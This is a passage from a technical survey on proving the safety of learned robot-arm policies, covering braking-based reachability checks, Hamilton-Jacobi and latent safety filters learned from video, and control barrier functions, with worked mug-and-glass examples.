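This makes the guarantee probabilistic. If each margin fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the spheres in Kwon and colleagues' method contain an arm with $n$ joints with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$. For seven joints and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, that is 99.2%, but it applies to a single time interval. A plan divided into 100 intervals, as in ARMTD, could have up to a 0.8% chance of failure in each, and adding these up leaves a guarantee of only about 20% for the whole plan. The true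 reliability is probably far higher, although the theorem does not prove this, because errors in neighbouring intervals tend to occur together and a sphere that is slightly too small matters only if an obstacle is right beside it.

The optimiser can also break the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires. It searches for motions that appear collision-free, so it may select those where the network's predicted spheres are too small.

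In return, CROWS saves 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per planning step compared with SPARROWS, but it reaches slightly fewer goals in the more crowded scenes, which makes it a poor trade for a certifier. Learned methods may be more useful for robots with many more joints. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2023) had such robots in mind when they trained a network to output the distance between an obstacle and the space an arm sweeps. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) continues this work, using a sphere-based model of the robot to generate the millions of training examples that such a network needs.

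### Braking motions and safety for all time

A motion that avoids collisions for the next half second may still leave the arm moving too fast to avoid one afterward, so the check has to include a way to stop. Suppose the software makes decisions at times $t_0, t_1, t_2$ and so on. Before each $t_k$, it takes the proposed motion from $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$, adds a braking motion that starts where that motion ends, and checks the combined motion for collisions.

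- If both are clear, the arm executes the proposed part. At $t_{k+1}$, it has a verified braking motion available.
- If either test fails, or the computer has not finished by $t_k$, the arm executes the braking motion that passed one step earlier and comes to rest.

Each test covers only a short time ahead, but safety for all time follows by induction. The arm starts at rest and clear of obstacles, so it can safely stay where it is. If it has a verified braking motion at $t_k$, it either continues to $t_{k+1}$ with a new verified one or brakes using the one it has. It therefore never executes an unverified motion, and once it stops, it cannot collide with stationary obstacles. The states from which the arm has a verified braking motion form an invariant set under this rule, whatever the policy proposes.

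ARMTD and SPARROWS both work this way, with braking built into every plan. A developer could connect a learned policy to either by using the policy's output as the target, so that the optimiser looks for the safe motion closest to that output. LARC suits the simpler arrangement in which the software accepts or rejects a chunk without changing it, provided the developer adds the braking motion before the test. LARC reconstructs the path between waypoints as a smooth curve. Its proof covers that curve, so the low-level controller has to follow it.

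The induction guarantees safety but not progress. Holmes and colleagues gave ARMTD seven difficult tasks, such as reaching from a sink to a cupboard. It stopped safely without completing any of them when its waypoints lay on a straight line to the goal. It completed five when the waypoints came from a planner that kept only the gripper clear of obstacles. A policy that keeps proposing the same unsafe motion would likewise leave the arm stopped.

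### People near the arm

A person can walk into the path of a motion that was clear when the arm began it. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, repeat the safety check many times during each action to catch this. Their reinforcement learning policy chooses target joint angles for a six-joint arm about five times per second, while the check can run about 250 times per second. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels two millimetres between checks, compared with 25 centimetres between calls to a policy like π0.

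At every check, the software calculates all the space the person could occupy before the arm could stop, assuming that none of the person's joints moves faster than 2 metres per second. It encloses the person and the robot in capsules and tests whether any of the person's capsules overlap the robot's. When the arm brakes, it stays on the path it was already following and slows down as hard as the manufacturer allows.

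In the mug scene, this makes the arm slow. If the gripper approaches the hand at speed $v$ and brakes at $a$, it needs $v/a$ seconds to stop, and the hand can move $2v/a$ metres towards it in that time. With an error of $e$ in the measured position of the hand, the gripper may continue only if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{2v}{a} + e.$$

With braking of 2.5 metres per second squared and an error of two centimetres, a gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second needs to be 47 centimetres from the hand. The hand is 20 centimetres from the mug, which limits the gripper to about 0.21 metres per second at that distance, before any allowance for computing time. Most of the required distance covers a sudden hand movement that will probably never happen, but the proof has to include it.

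Thumm and Althoff guarantee that the arm is stationary before a person can touch it. The person can still bump into the stopped arm, which may be holding something dangerous, such as hot coffee.

The check runs during and after training, so the policy can try any action while it learns. Thumm and Althoff report that this improved learning considerably, because collisions no longer ended the robot's attempts early. They tested the system in simulation with recorded human movements.

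### Assumptions behind the proof

The arm has to follow the verified motion closely. Holmes and colleagues cite controllers that keep each joint within about 0.01 radians of its planned angle when nothing disturbs the arm. If the gripper is 0.8 metres from the shoulder, an error of that size in the shoulder alone moves the gripper by 8 millimetres. A developer can add a bound on this error to every enclosure, but Thumm and Althoff assume exact tracking in their main method, and Feng and colleagues leave tracking error to future work. A heavy mug or a blow to the arm could push the error past a bound that the developer measured with an empty gripper.

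The software also has to know where the obstacles are and how large they could be. SPARROWS receives a shape known to contain each obstacle, and LARC receives fixed boxes. When Holmes and colleagues put a box, a vase and a small drone in front of a real arm without warning, ARMTD avoided them, but a motion-capture system supplied their positions. A kitchen camera would give less accurate positions, so the developer would have to enlarge each obstacle by a bound on the perception error. Michaux, Chen and colleagues suggest treating any hidden part of the scene as an obstacle, which is safe but can leave the arm with nowhere to move.

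These margins add up in the 50-millimetre gap between the mug and the glass. A perception error bound of 18 millimetres, a tracking error of 8 and LARC's required clearance of 10 total 36 millimetres. This leaves 14 millimetres for a gripper finger, before counting the margin for movement or the difference between the finger and its capsule. The policy could turn the gripper so that no finger enters the gap, but the check can only reject the first attempt, not produce the turn.

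The software must allow contact with the mug, or it would reject every grasp. Once the gripper has closed, the mug becomes part of the moving arm and needs its own enclosure. The check needs a signal when this change happens, and if the learned policy provides that signal, the proof depends on the policy. Even if the path is clear, braking may spill the coffee, and stopping is only one kind of fallback.

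## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and safety values learned from images

The checks described so far accept a motion only if the arm can brake safely at the end of it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, considers every sequence of actions the robot could take, including swerving or putting the mug down. It also works for hazards other than collisions, because the developer can choose any measure of how close a state is to failure. For each state, the method calculates a safety value, which is the smallest margin to failure from then on if the robot acts as safely as possible.

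### The worst future margin

The developer starts with a margin function $l(x)$, which is negative if state $x$ is a failure and zero or positive if it is not. For a collision, the margin is usually the distance to the obstacle. For the mug, it could be how many more degrees the mug can tilt before the coffee reaches the rim. If there are several hazards, the developer can use the smallest of their margins. The safety value is

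$$V(x) = \max_{u_0, u_1, \dots}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; l(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The minimum gives the worst moment of one possible future, and the maximum selects the action sequence $u_0, u_1, \dots$ whose worst moment is least bad. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that the states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. From any state outside this set, the robot will fail whatever it does.

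Nobody can try every sequence of actions, so the method uses a recursion that looks one step ahead:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u \in U} V(f(x,u)) \Big\}.$$

$U$ is the set of actions the robot can execute, and $f(x,u)$ is the state one step after action $u$. The first term is the current margin, and the second is the value of the best state the robot can reach in one step. Because the equation takes the smaller of the two, a later success cannot make up for a failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards, so a large enough reward for delivering the mug could outweigh a spill.

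For the gripper in the earlier example, which brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the safety value is its distance from the motionless hand minus its stopping distance, or $d - v^2/5$. At 8 centimetres and 0.5 metres per second, the value is 3 centimetres. Suppose the robot chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. If it brakes, the gripper is 4.25 centimetres away after one step and moving at 0.25 metres per second, so the value is still 3 centimetres. If it keeps its speed, the gripper is 3 centimetres away but needs 5 centimetres to stop, so the value falls to −2 centimetres.

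A safety filter can use this function both to test the policy's action and to choose a safe replacement. It passes the action if the next state has a value of at least zero, and otherwise replaces it with the action that leads to the highest value. From any state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the system in the set, so the set is invariant under this filter. If the hand can move too, the proof has to use the lowest value over all the movements the hand could make.

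### Why a grid fails for an arm

The standard numerical method stores $V$ at the points of a grid and applies the recursion until the numbers stop changing. For a car described by its position and heading, 50 points per variable make 125,000 cells. The seven positions and seven velocities of a seven-joint arm make

$$50^{14} \approx 6 \times 10^{23}$$

cells before the grid includes a single object. Ten points per variable would still need $10^{14}$ cells, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each, and the grid points for a joint that turns through 300 degrees would be more than 30 degrees apart. A glass that can slide and topple adds up to 12 more variables.

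Wang and colleagues recommend the grid method for systems with few variables and known equations, where it comes closest to the largest safe set. Developers can sometimes split a larger system into smaller ones, but this takes extra design work. For systems with many variables, Wang and colleagues recommend learning the safety value. More memory would not make the grid method work for the mug, because the developer has neither equations for the coffee in this scene nor a formula that recognises a spill in an image.

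### Learning the value from robot video

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replace both the equations and the formula with neural networks. They call the result a latent safety filter.

The developer first trains a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. Its encoder compresses camera images and robot measurements into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from $z$ and an action. For a task with an open bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories. The robot arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled Skittles in the other 150. Each latent state contained about 98,000 numbers.

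People then label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to output a positive number $l(z)$ for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. The classifier replaces the margin function, but its output has no physical unit, so a margin of 0.3 does not correspond to any distance or number of sweets.

The next step uses reinforcement learning to learn $V$ and a safe policy. All the practice takes place in sequences that the world model predicts, which researchers call imagination, so the robot doesn't have to spill any more sweets. Each sequence starts from a recorded image. The recursion becomes

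$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,l(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, l(z),\; \max_{u}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big] \Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over predictions, for world models whose predictions are random. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, ensures that the calculation converges to a single solution.

Both changes weaken the original definition. Suppose every safe state has a margin of 1, a spill has a margin of −1, and a spill is unavoidable in $k$ steps. The discounted value is then $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.85$, a spill five steps away gives a value of 0.11, which counts as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the value is negative for a spill up to about 6,900 steps away. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) raises $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.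 Averaging can also make a dangerous action count as safe. If an action leads to a value of −1 in one predicted outcome out of ten and 1 in the rest, the average is 0.8 and the filter allows the action. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several predictions instead.

At runtime, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the policy's next action. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the safe policy takes over for that step. The threshold is zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors and delays. Their filter ran 15 times per second and used no information about the policy it was filtering, so they could use the same filter for two learned policies and a human operator.

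### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their learned filter on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could calculate the exact safety value on a grid. The filter judged about 1.4% of the unsafe states to be safe. They then started the car in 250 states from which the exact controller could always avoid the obstacle. The learned safe policy, which supplies the filter's replacement actions, avoided the obstacle from 240 of these states and collided from the other 10.

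In a simulated manipulation task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, a rule that no collision check can express. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the policy knocked over a red block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the filtered failure rate is about 10% to 34%. In one example, the safety value turned negative 14 steps before the blocks had fallen far enough for the classifier to detect a failure.

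The real arm had to lift the open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in, so that the policy would spill them once the seal was removed. With the seal gone, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, performed equally well with and without the filter, spilling a single sweet in 15 runs.

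The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, and that the transition model predicted they would move like it. This kind of failure is worrying for a certifier because it can happen when nothing in the image looks unusual.

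The filter can also disrupt the task, because it intervenes only at the last moment and then chooses the action that leads furthest from failure, even if a milder correction would let the task continue. Nakamura (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, reports that a filter with smoother corrections doubled the task completion rate compared with switching in this way. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* describes a similar alternative for a robot hand, in which a parameter sets how strongly the filter corrects the policy near the safety boundary.

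### Changing the constraint

A filter trained to prevent spills must be retrained to prevent any other kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets in the wrong part of the table. The margin is then the negative similarity between the current latent state and that image. Any recorded image can serve as the constraint during training, so the value function learns to handle many constraints.

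The world model's latent states worked poorly for this comparison. In a simulated car test, a filter that used them directly misclassified 48% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained another network to extract the features that matter for failure, which reduced the error to 8%. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle misclassified 4%, so the filter that allowed the constraint to change was still less accurate.

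Agrawal and colleagues also tested AnySafe on a real arm that swept sweets across a table. They recorded 30 movements that pushed the sweets towards a forbidden region, then replayed them with the filter. Fewer than 2% of the measured distances to the region fell below the limit. The threshold came from conformal prediction on labelled pairs of images, which guarantees how often the similarity measure recognises a failure. This guarantee does not cover errors in the learned safety value, which they assume are small. The method also works only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data, so a user could not specify a broken glass as a constraint if no recording contained one.

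*CrossSafe* (2026) works towards safety filters that transfer from one robot body to another, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works towards filters that take constraints written in natural language.

### When the world model predicts wrongly

A world model trained on few failures may predict that a dangerous action will end safely. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate the region as safe.

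Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several small networks, five in the manipulation tasks, each predict the next latent state, and the filter measures their disagreement $u$ after removing the part due to ordinary randomness. The new margin is

$$\tilde l(z,u) = \min\{\, l(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. It becomes negative when the classifier detects a failure or the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The safe policy therefore learns to stay in situations that the world model knows. If even the safe policy's action leads to high disagreement, the robot halts and asks for help.

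Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block on the bottom one. The table gives results for 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
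| UNISafe without removing ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the original filter, but it intervened about five times as often, and one run in five still failed. Seo and colleagues also had a real robot arm replay 50 movements that had made a Jenga tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the original filter.

The threshold for the block task came from 100 held-out trajectories. On a new trajectory of the same kind, there is at least a 95% probability that the networks' disagreement exceeds the threshold in no more than 5% of steps. This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not limit missed hazards. Networks trained on the same recordings can also agree on a wrong prediction.

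Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement barely changed before the car crashed. Their filter compares each prediction with the latent state encoded from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value, and decides whether to intervene based on that value.

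The radius adapts through a method called adaptive conformal inference. Its current error rate $\alpha_t$ changes after every step according to

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last prediction error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. With their target $\alpha = 0.2$ and step size $\lambda = 0.05$, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01. The rate stays level if one step in five is a miss. This long-run average does not require exchangeable data, but Cao and Bansal also limit the radius, and the limit comes from calibration trajectories that do have to be exchangeable with new ones.

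The researchers tested their filter on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they compared four filters on replays of successful and failed throws, under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, and with camera images that arrived ten steps late. With late images, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the next best. In simulation, the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model, UNISafe had fewer failures, but the arm often stalled.

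The accompanying theorem is much weaker than these results. It limits the fraction of steps in which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, the limit for a ten-second task of 150 steps is

$$0.2 + 0.25 + \frac{17}{150} \approx 0.56,$$

and it holds with a probability of only 75%. The true latent state could therefore lie outside the region that the filter searched in more than half of the steps. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety, and that its interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration data contain no recovery movements.

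### What calibration can restore

The proof behind the recursion requires the true equations of motion, the true margin and the exact safety value. A latent safety filter uses learned approximations of all three, so even if the recursion were solved perfectly, the proof would apply to the world model and not to the physical scene. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

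Calibration can restore a limit on how often the filter passes unsafe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, collect unsafe actions not used in training and record the risk score that the filter gives each one. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold so that a new unsafe action passes with a probability of at most $\delta$. With 99 unsafe actions and a $\delta$ of 1%, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. With a poor scoring method, the filter usually refuses more safe actions.

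This keeps the robot safe only if the backup policy works whenever the filter refuses an action. Mootz and colleagues consider states from which the backup avoids failure and reaches a set that it never leaves. If the robot starts in such a state and the calibration data are exchangeable with the new case, the probability that it leaves these recoverable states in the next step is at most $\delta$. A learned backup may not meet this condition, as the ten avoidable collisions in the car test show.

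The bound also covers only one step, so the risks add up over a task, as they do over the intervals of a CROWS plan. Proving 99% safety this way for a ten-second task of 150 steps would require a $\delta$ of 1 in 15,000. The developer would need at least 14,999 independent unsafe actions, after each of which the backup could not prevent failure. Collecting them may be feasible in simulation, but on a real arm it would mean almost 15,000 spills.

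Calibration cannot help the filter distinguish states that have the same latent state. If a half-full mug and a full one look the same from the side, the filter has to refuse quick lifts of both to prevent spills from the full one, even though lifting the half-full one quickly is safe. Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping similar latent states and actions, then calculating the share of safe actions that fall into a group with at least one unsafe action. Any filter that makes one decision per group has to refuse at least that share of safe actions to reject every recorded unsafe action.

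One study compared three ways of adding safety labels to a world model in a visual navigation task. A separate encoder trained only on those labels had the smallest share of unsafe actions, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions at the same error rate. A separate encoder can keep details that the world model's own encoder discards, but no encoder can recover information the cameras don't capture, such as the level of coffee in a mug seen only from the side.

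## Control barrier functions and the safety filter

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set. A safety filter limits how fast the function may decrease, so that it never becomes negative. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the best possible future from every state, whereas developers usually build a barrier function from something simple, such as the distance between the gripper and a glass. The filter then slows the arm gradually as it nears the limit. Most of the work in a proof is showing that this function is a valid barrier for the real arm.

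### The barrier condition

Suppose that the state changes according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, $f$ describes the motion without a command and $g$ the effect of the command. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a control barrier function if every state has at least one permitted command for which

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

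Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number the developer chooses. Their definition also allows other increasing functions of $h$ on the right-hand side.

The filter looks for the command closest to the policy's command $u_\pi$ that meets the condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

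The safety filter solves a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity subject to linear inequalities. A computer can solve a small one in well under a millisecond. If the policy's command already meets the barrier condition, the filter passes it unchanged. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the approach on cruise control and lane keeping.

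Suppose a gripper is 100 millimetres outside the keep-out margin around a glass, $h$ is this distance, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. If the command sets the gripper's velocity directly, the gripper may approach at no more than $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ metres per second. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second towards the glass, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2. The limit falls to 0.1 at a distance of 50 millimetres and to 0.02 at 10 millimetres. If the policy keeps commanding 0.5 metres per second, the distance in metres shrinks as $0.1e^{-2t}$, to 14 millimetres after one second and 2 millimetres after two, but it never reaches zero.

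The obstacle's movement also counts toward the closing speed. If the limit is 0.2 metres per second and a hand approaches at 0.1, the gripper may move toward it at up to 0.1. If the hand approaches at 0.3, the gripper must retreat at 0.1 or faster.

### Why the condition gives invariance

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in the set where $h \ge 0$ exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any state on the boundary, where $h = 0$. On the boundary, the right-hand side of the barrier condition is zero, so the condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$ and Nagumo's theorem applies. Inside the set, the condition implies

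$$h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\, e^{-\alpha t},$$

which is positive whenever the robot starts inside.

The theorem requires the gradient of $h$, its slope with respect to the state, to be non-zero on the boundary. If $h$ were the cube of the distance, its rate of change at the boundary would be zero at any speed, and the test would pass a gripper moving straight into the glass. The filtered command must also vary without jumps as the state changes. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program produces such a command.

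The filter is practical because the condition applies throughout the safe set, not just on its boundary. A filter that acted only on the boundary would let the gripper arrive at full speed and then require an instant stop. Some earlier methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, which would stop the gripper from ever moving closer to the glass. Ames and colleagues also point out that the condition helps after a small violation. When $h$ is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so the filter has to drive the robot back towards the safe set.

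### From one point to a whole arm

Forward kinematics gives the position of any point on the arm as a function of the joint angles, $y_i = \varphi_i(q)$. The Jacobian $J_i(q)$ is the matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of that point. A barrier function defined in the workspace therefore gives one constraint for each point:

$$\nabla h(y_i)^\top J_i(q)\,\dot q + \frac{\partial h}{\partial t} \ge -\alpha\, h(y_i).$$

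The second term accounts for moving obstacles. The joint angles are known when the software solves the program, so the constraint is linear in the joint velocities $\dot q$.

Take an arm stretched out straight, with the gripper 0.8 metres from the shoulder and 0.4 metres from the elbow, and the glass to one side. If the joints turn towards the glass at $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ radians per second, the limit from the example becomes

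$$0.8\,\omega_1 + 0.4\,\omega_2 \le 0.2.$$

Suppose the policy turns only the shoulder, at 0.625 radians per second, which moves the gripper at 0.5 metres per second. The pair of joint velocities closest to this command that meets the limit is 0.325 for the shoulder and −0.15 for the elbow. The arm is safe, but its elbow now turns backwards, which the policy did not command.

Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, address this side effect. Operational space describes the position and orientation of the gripper, which is what many learned policies command. Their filter minimises

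$$\lVert W_o J(\dot q - \dot q_\pi) \rVert^2 + \lVert W_j N(\dot q - \dot q_\pi) \rVert^2,$$

where $\dot q_\pi$ is the joint velocity that would carry out the policy's command. The first term measures the change in the gripper's motion. In the second, the matrix $N$ picks out joint movements that leave the gripper still, such as swinging the elbow. The weights $W_o$ and $W_j$ set how much each change matters. With the first term alone, the filter could swing the elbow for no reason.

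Morton and Pavone simulated a seven-joint arm covered by 21 spheres and used a separate barrier function for each rule. The table gives the average number of times per second that their software could solve the program.

| Rule | Constraints | Velocity control | Torque control, full dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid poses in which the gripper cannot move in some direction | 1 | 10,730 | 2,950 |
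| Keep the gripper inside a box | 6 | 22,490 | 3,540 |
| Respect the joint limits | 14 | 13,410 | 3,360 |
| Keep every sphere clear of an obstacle | 21 | 5,920 | 2,600 |
| Keep every sphere inside a box | 126 | 4,960 | 2,240 |
| All of these | 168 | 3,210 | 1,890 |

An operator steered the simulated gripper towards each limit in turn, and none of the 168 functions became negative. With 50 spherical obstacles on a table, the program had more than 1,000 constraints and still ran well over 100 times per second under velocity control, so computing time is unlikely to be the main difficulty in certifying such a filter. Once the gripper holds the mug, the mug's tilt depends only on the joint angles, so a developer could limit tilt in the same way, though this would not prevent spills from hard braking.

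### Poisson safety functions

Spheres exaggerate the size of the arm and of the obstacles. The exact distance to the nearest obstacle avoids this, but its gradient jumps wherever two obstacles are equally near. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, show in simulation that these jumps can make a filtered robot oscillate. They calculate a smoother function from an occupancy map, a grid that records which parts of the scene contain obstacles. The function solves Poisson's equation,

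$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2} = f < 0 \;\text{ in free space}, \qquad h = 0 \;\text{ on every obstacle surface}.$$

The solution resembles the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls and obstacles stay at zero degrees. It is positive throughout the free space, and its slope is non-zero at every surface, as Nagumo's theorem requires. The developer chooses $f$, and a smooth $f$ gives a smooth $h$.

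In one dimension, with two obstacles a distance $L$ apart and $f = -2/L$, the solution is

$$h(x) = x\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right).$$

Across a 50-millimetre gap, the Poisson function $h$ rises to 12.5 millimetres in the middle, where its slope passes smoothly through zero. The distance function rises to 25 millimetres there, and its slope jumps from 1 to −1. Because $h$ differs from the distance, a certifier can't read the clearance directly from the value of $h$.

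Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, extend this to a whole arm. They choose sample points so that every part of the arm's surface lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a sample, and they enlarge every obstacle by $\varepsilon$ before solving the equation. If all the samples stay outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole surface stays outside the real ones, including the parts between samples that a filter protecting only selected points would leave unprotected.

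The experiments used the filter on a real seven-joint arm. Covering the arm took 30 samples with $\varepsilon$ at 100 millimetres and 121 with $\varepsilon$ at 50 millimetres. On average, solving Poisson's equation took 2 milliseconds and solving the quadratic program took 3. The function stayed positive at every sample when an operator steered the arm towards boxes and spheres, and when a second arm carrying a ball moved into the first arm's workspace. The software calculated the second arm's position from its joint sensors and a simplified model, so the experiment did not test detection by camera.

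The enlargement seriously restricts the robot on a crowded table. The mug is 50 millimetres from the glass, so with $\varepsilon$ at 100 millimetres the filter would keep the gripper from reaching between them. A smaller $\varepsilon$ needs more samples and, to be useful, a finer grid. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) combines a 3-centimetre grid over the workspace with a 1-centimetre grid around the task. One cycle takes 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 262 for a 1-centimetre grid everywhere. The method also covers a held object with samples. In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23% to 91% for one VLA policy.

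### Enough force to brake

The barrier condition limits how fast the gripper may approach, but the motors must also be able to slow it down in time. A gripper that follows the limit exactly decelerates at $\alpha$ times its speed, so it brakes hardest when the filter first acts. At 0.5 metres per second, an $\alpha$ of 2 requires a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. An $\alpha$ of 20 requires 10, and the filter first acts only 25 millimetres from the margin. An arm that can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared needs 50 millimetres to stop, so it would cross the margin at about 0.35 metres per second. The safety proof fails in this case because the motors cannot execute any command that meets the condition.

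An $\alpha$ of at most 5 solves the problem for this gripper. Morton and Pavone advise raising $\alpha$ from 1 until the arm nearly reaches its velocity or torque limits in fast motions, but this tuning doesn't prove that the limits always suffice.

In some systems, no value of $\alpha$ can help. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, give the example $\dot x = x + u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1 and a safe set of $x \le 2$. At $x = 2$, even the strongest command leaves $x$ growing at a rate of 1, so the system leaves the set. Their repair is to find a smaller set that the limited command can hold. They define a new function from the worst permitted command,

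$$b_1(x) = \min_{u} \big[\dot h(x,u) + \alpha_0 h(x)\big],$$

and keep only the states where both $h$ and $b_1$ are non-negative. With $h = 2 - x$ and $\alpha_0 = 2$, this gives $b_1 = 3 - 3x$, so the smaller set is $x \le 1$. At $x = 1$ the command $u = -1$ holds the system still, and from any larger value it cannot. If $b_1$ fails the test too, the developer repeats the step or chooses a different $\alpha_0$.

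For the gripper, the earlier stopping-distance inequality describes such a set, with the barrier $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. Full braking always meets the barrier condition inside this set. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) similarly adds the margin needed to stop movement towards the boundary. Ames and colleagues also describe barriers calculated from the outcome of a fixed evasive manoeuvre, which is in effect a backup controller.

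### Velocity control and torque control

Many robots accept torque commands, which determine how the joints accelerate. The rate at which the distance to the glass changes depends on the current velocity, which a torque does not immediately affect. The torque therefore does not appear in the barrier condition, and the quadratic program cannot enforce the condition by changing the torque.

A high-order barrier function restores the connection by treating the condition itself as a second function that must stay non-negative:

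$$h_2 = \dot h + \alpha h, \qquad \dot h_2 \ge -\alpha_2 h_2.$$

The derivative of $h_2$ contains the acceleration, so the torque appears in the new constraint. The proof requires both functions to be non-negative at the start. A gripper 100 millimetres from the margin and moving towards it at 0.5 metres per second has $h = 0.1$ but $h_2 = -0.5 + 0.2 = -0.3$, so the proof does not cover it, even though it hasn't touched anything. Bahati and colleagues use a related method called backstepping, which subtracts a penalty from $h$ when the velocity differs from a safe one.

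The alternative is to filter velocities and rely on the low-level controller to follow them. *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (Singletary, Guffey and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to a full-size cooking robot. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues cite Singletary, Guffey and colleagues' result that velocity-level safety carries over to the full dynamics if tracking is accurate. According to *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020), a barrier that ignores the dynamics and the tracking does not guarantee safety, though a suitable $\alpha$ can still achieve it.

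Morton and Pavone argue that the tracking assumption fails in fast motions, when the motors may be too weak to produce the safe velocity in time. In their simulation of such a motion, both the velocity filter and the torque filter kept the gripper in the safe set, but only the torque filter kept the arm on its path. But adding torque limits to the program does not by itself guarantee safety, so torque control still needs a barrier designed for those limits.

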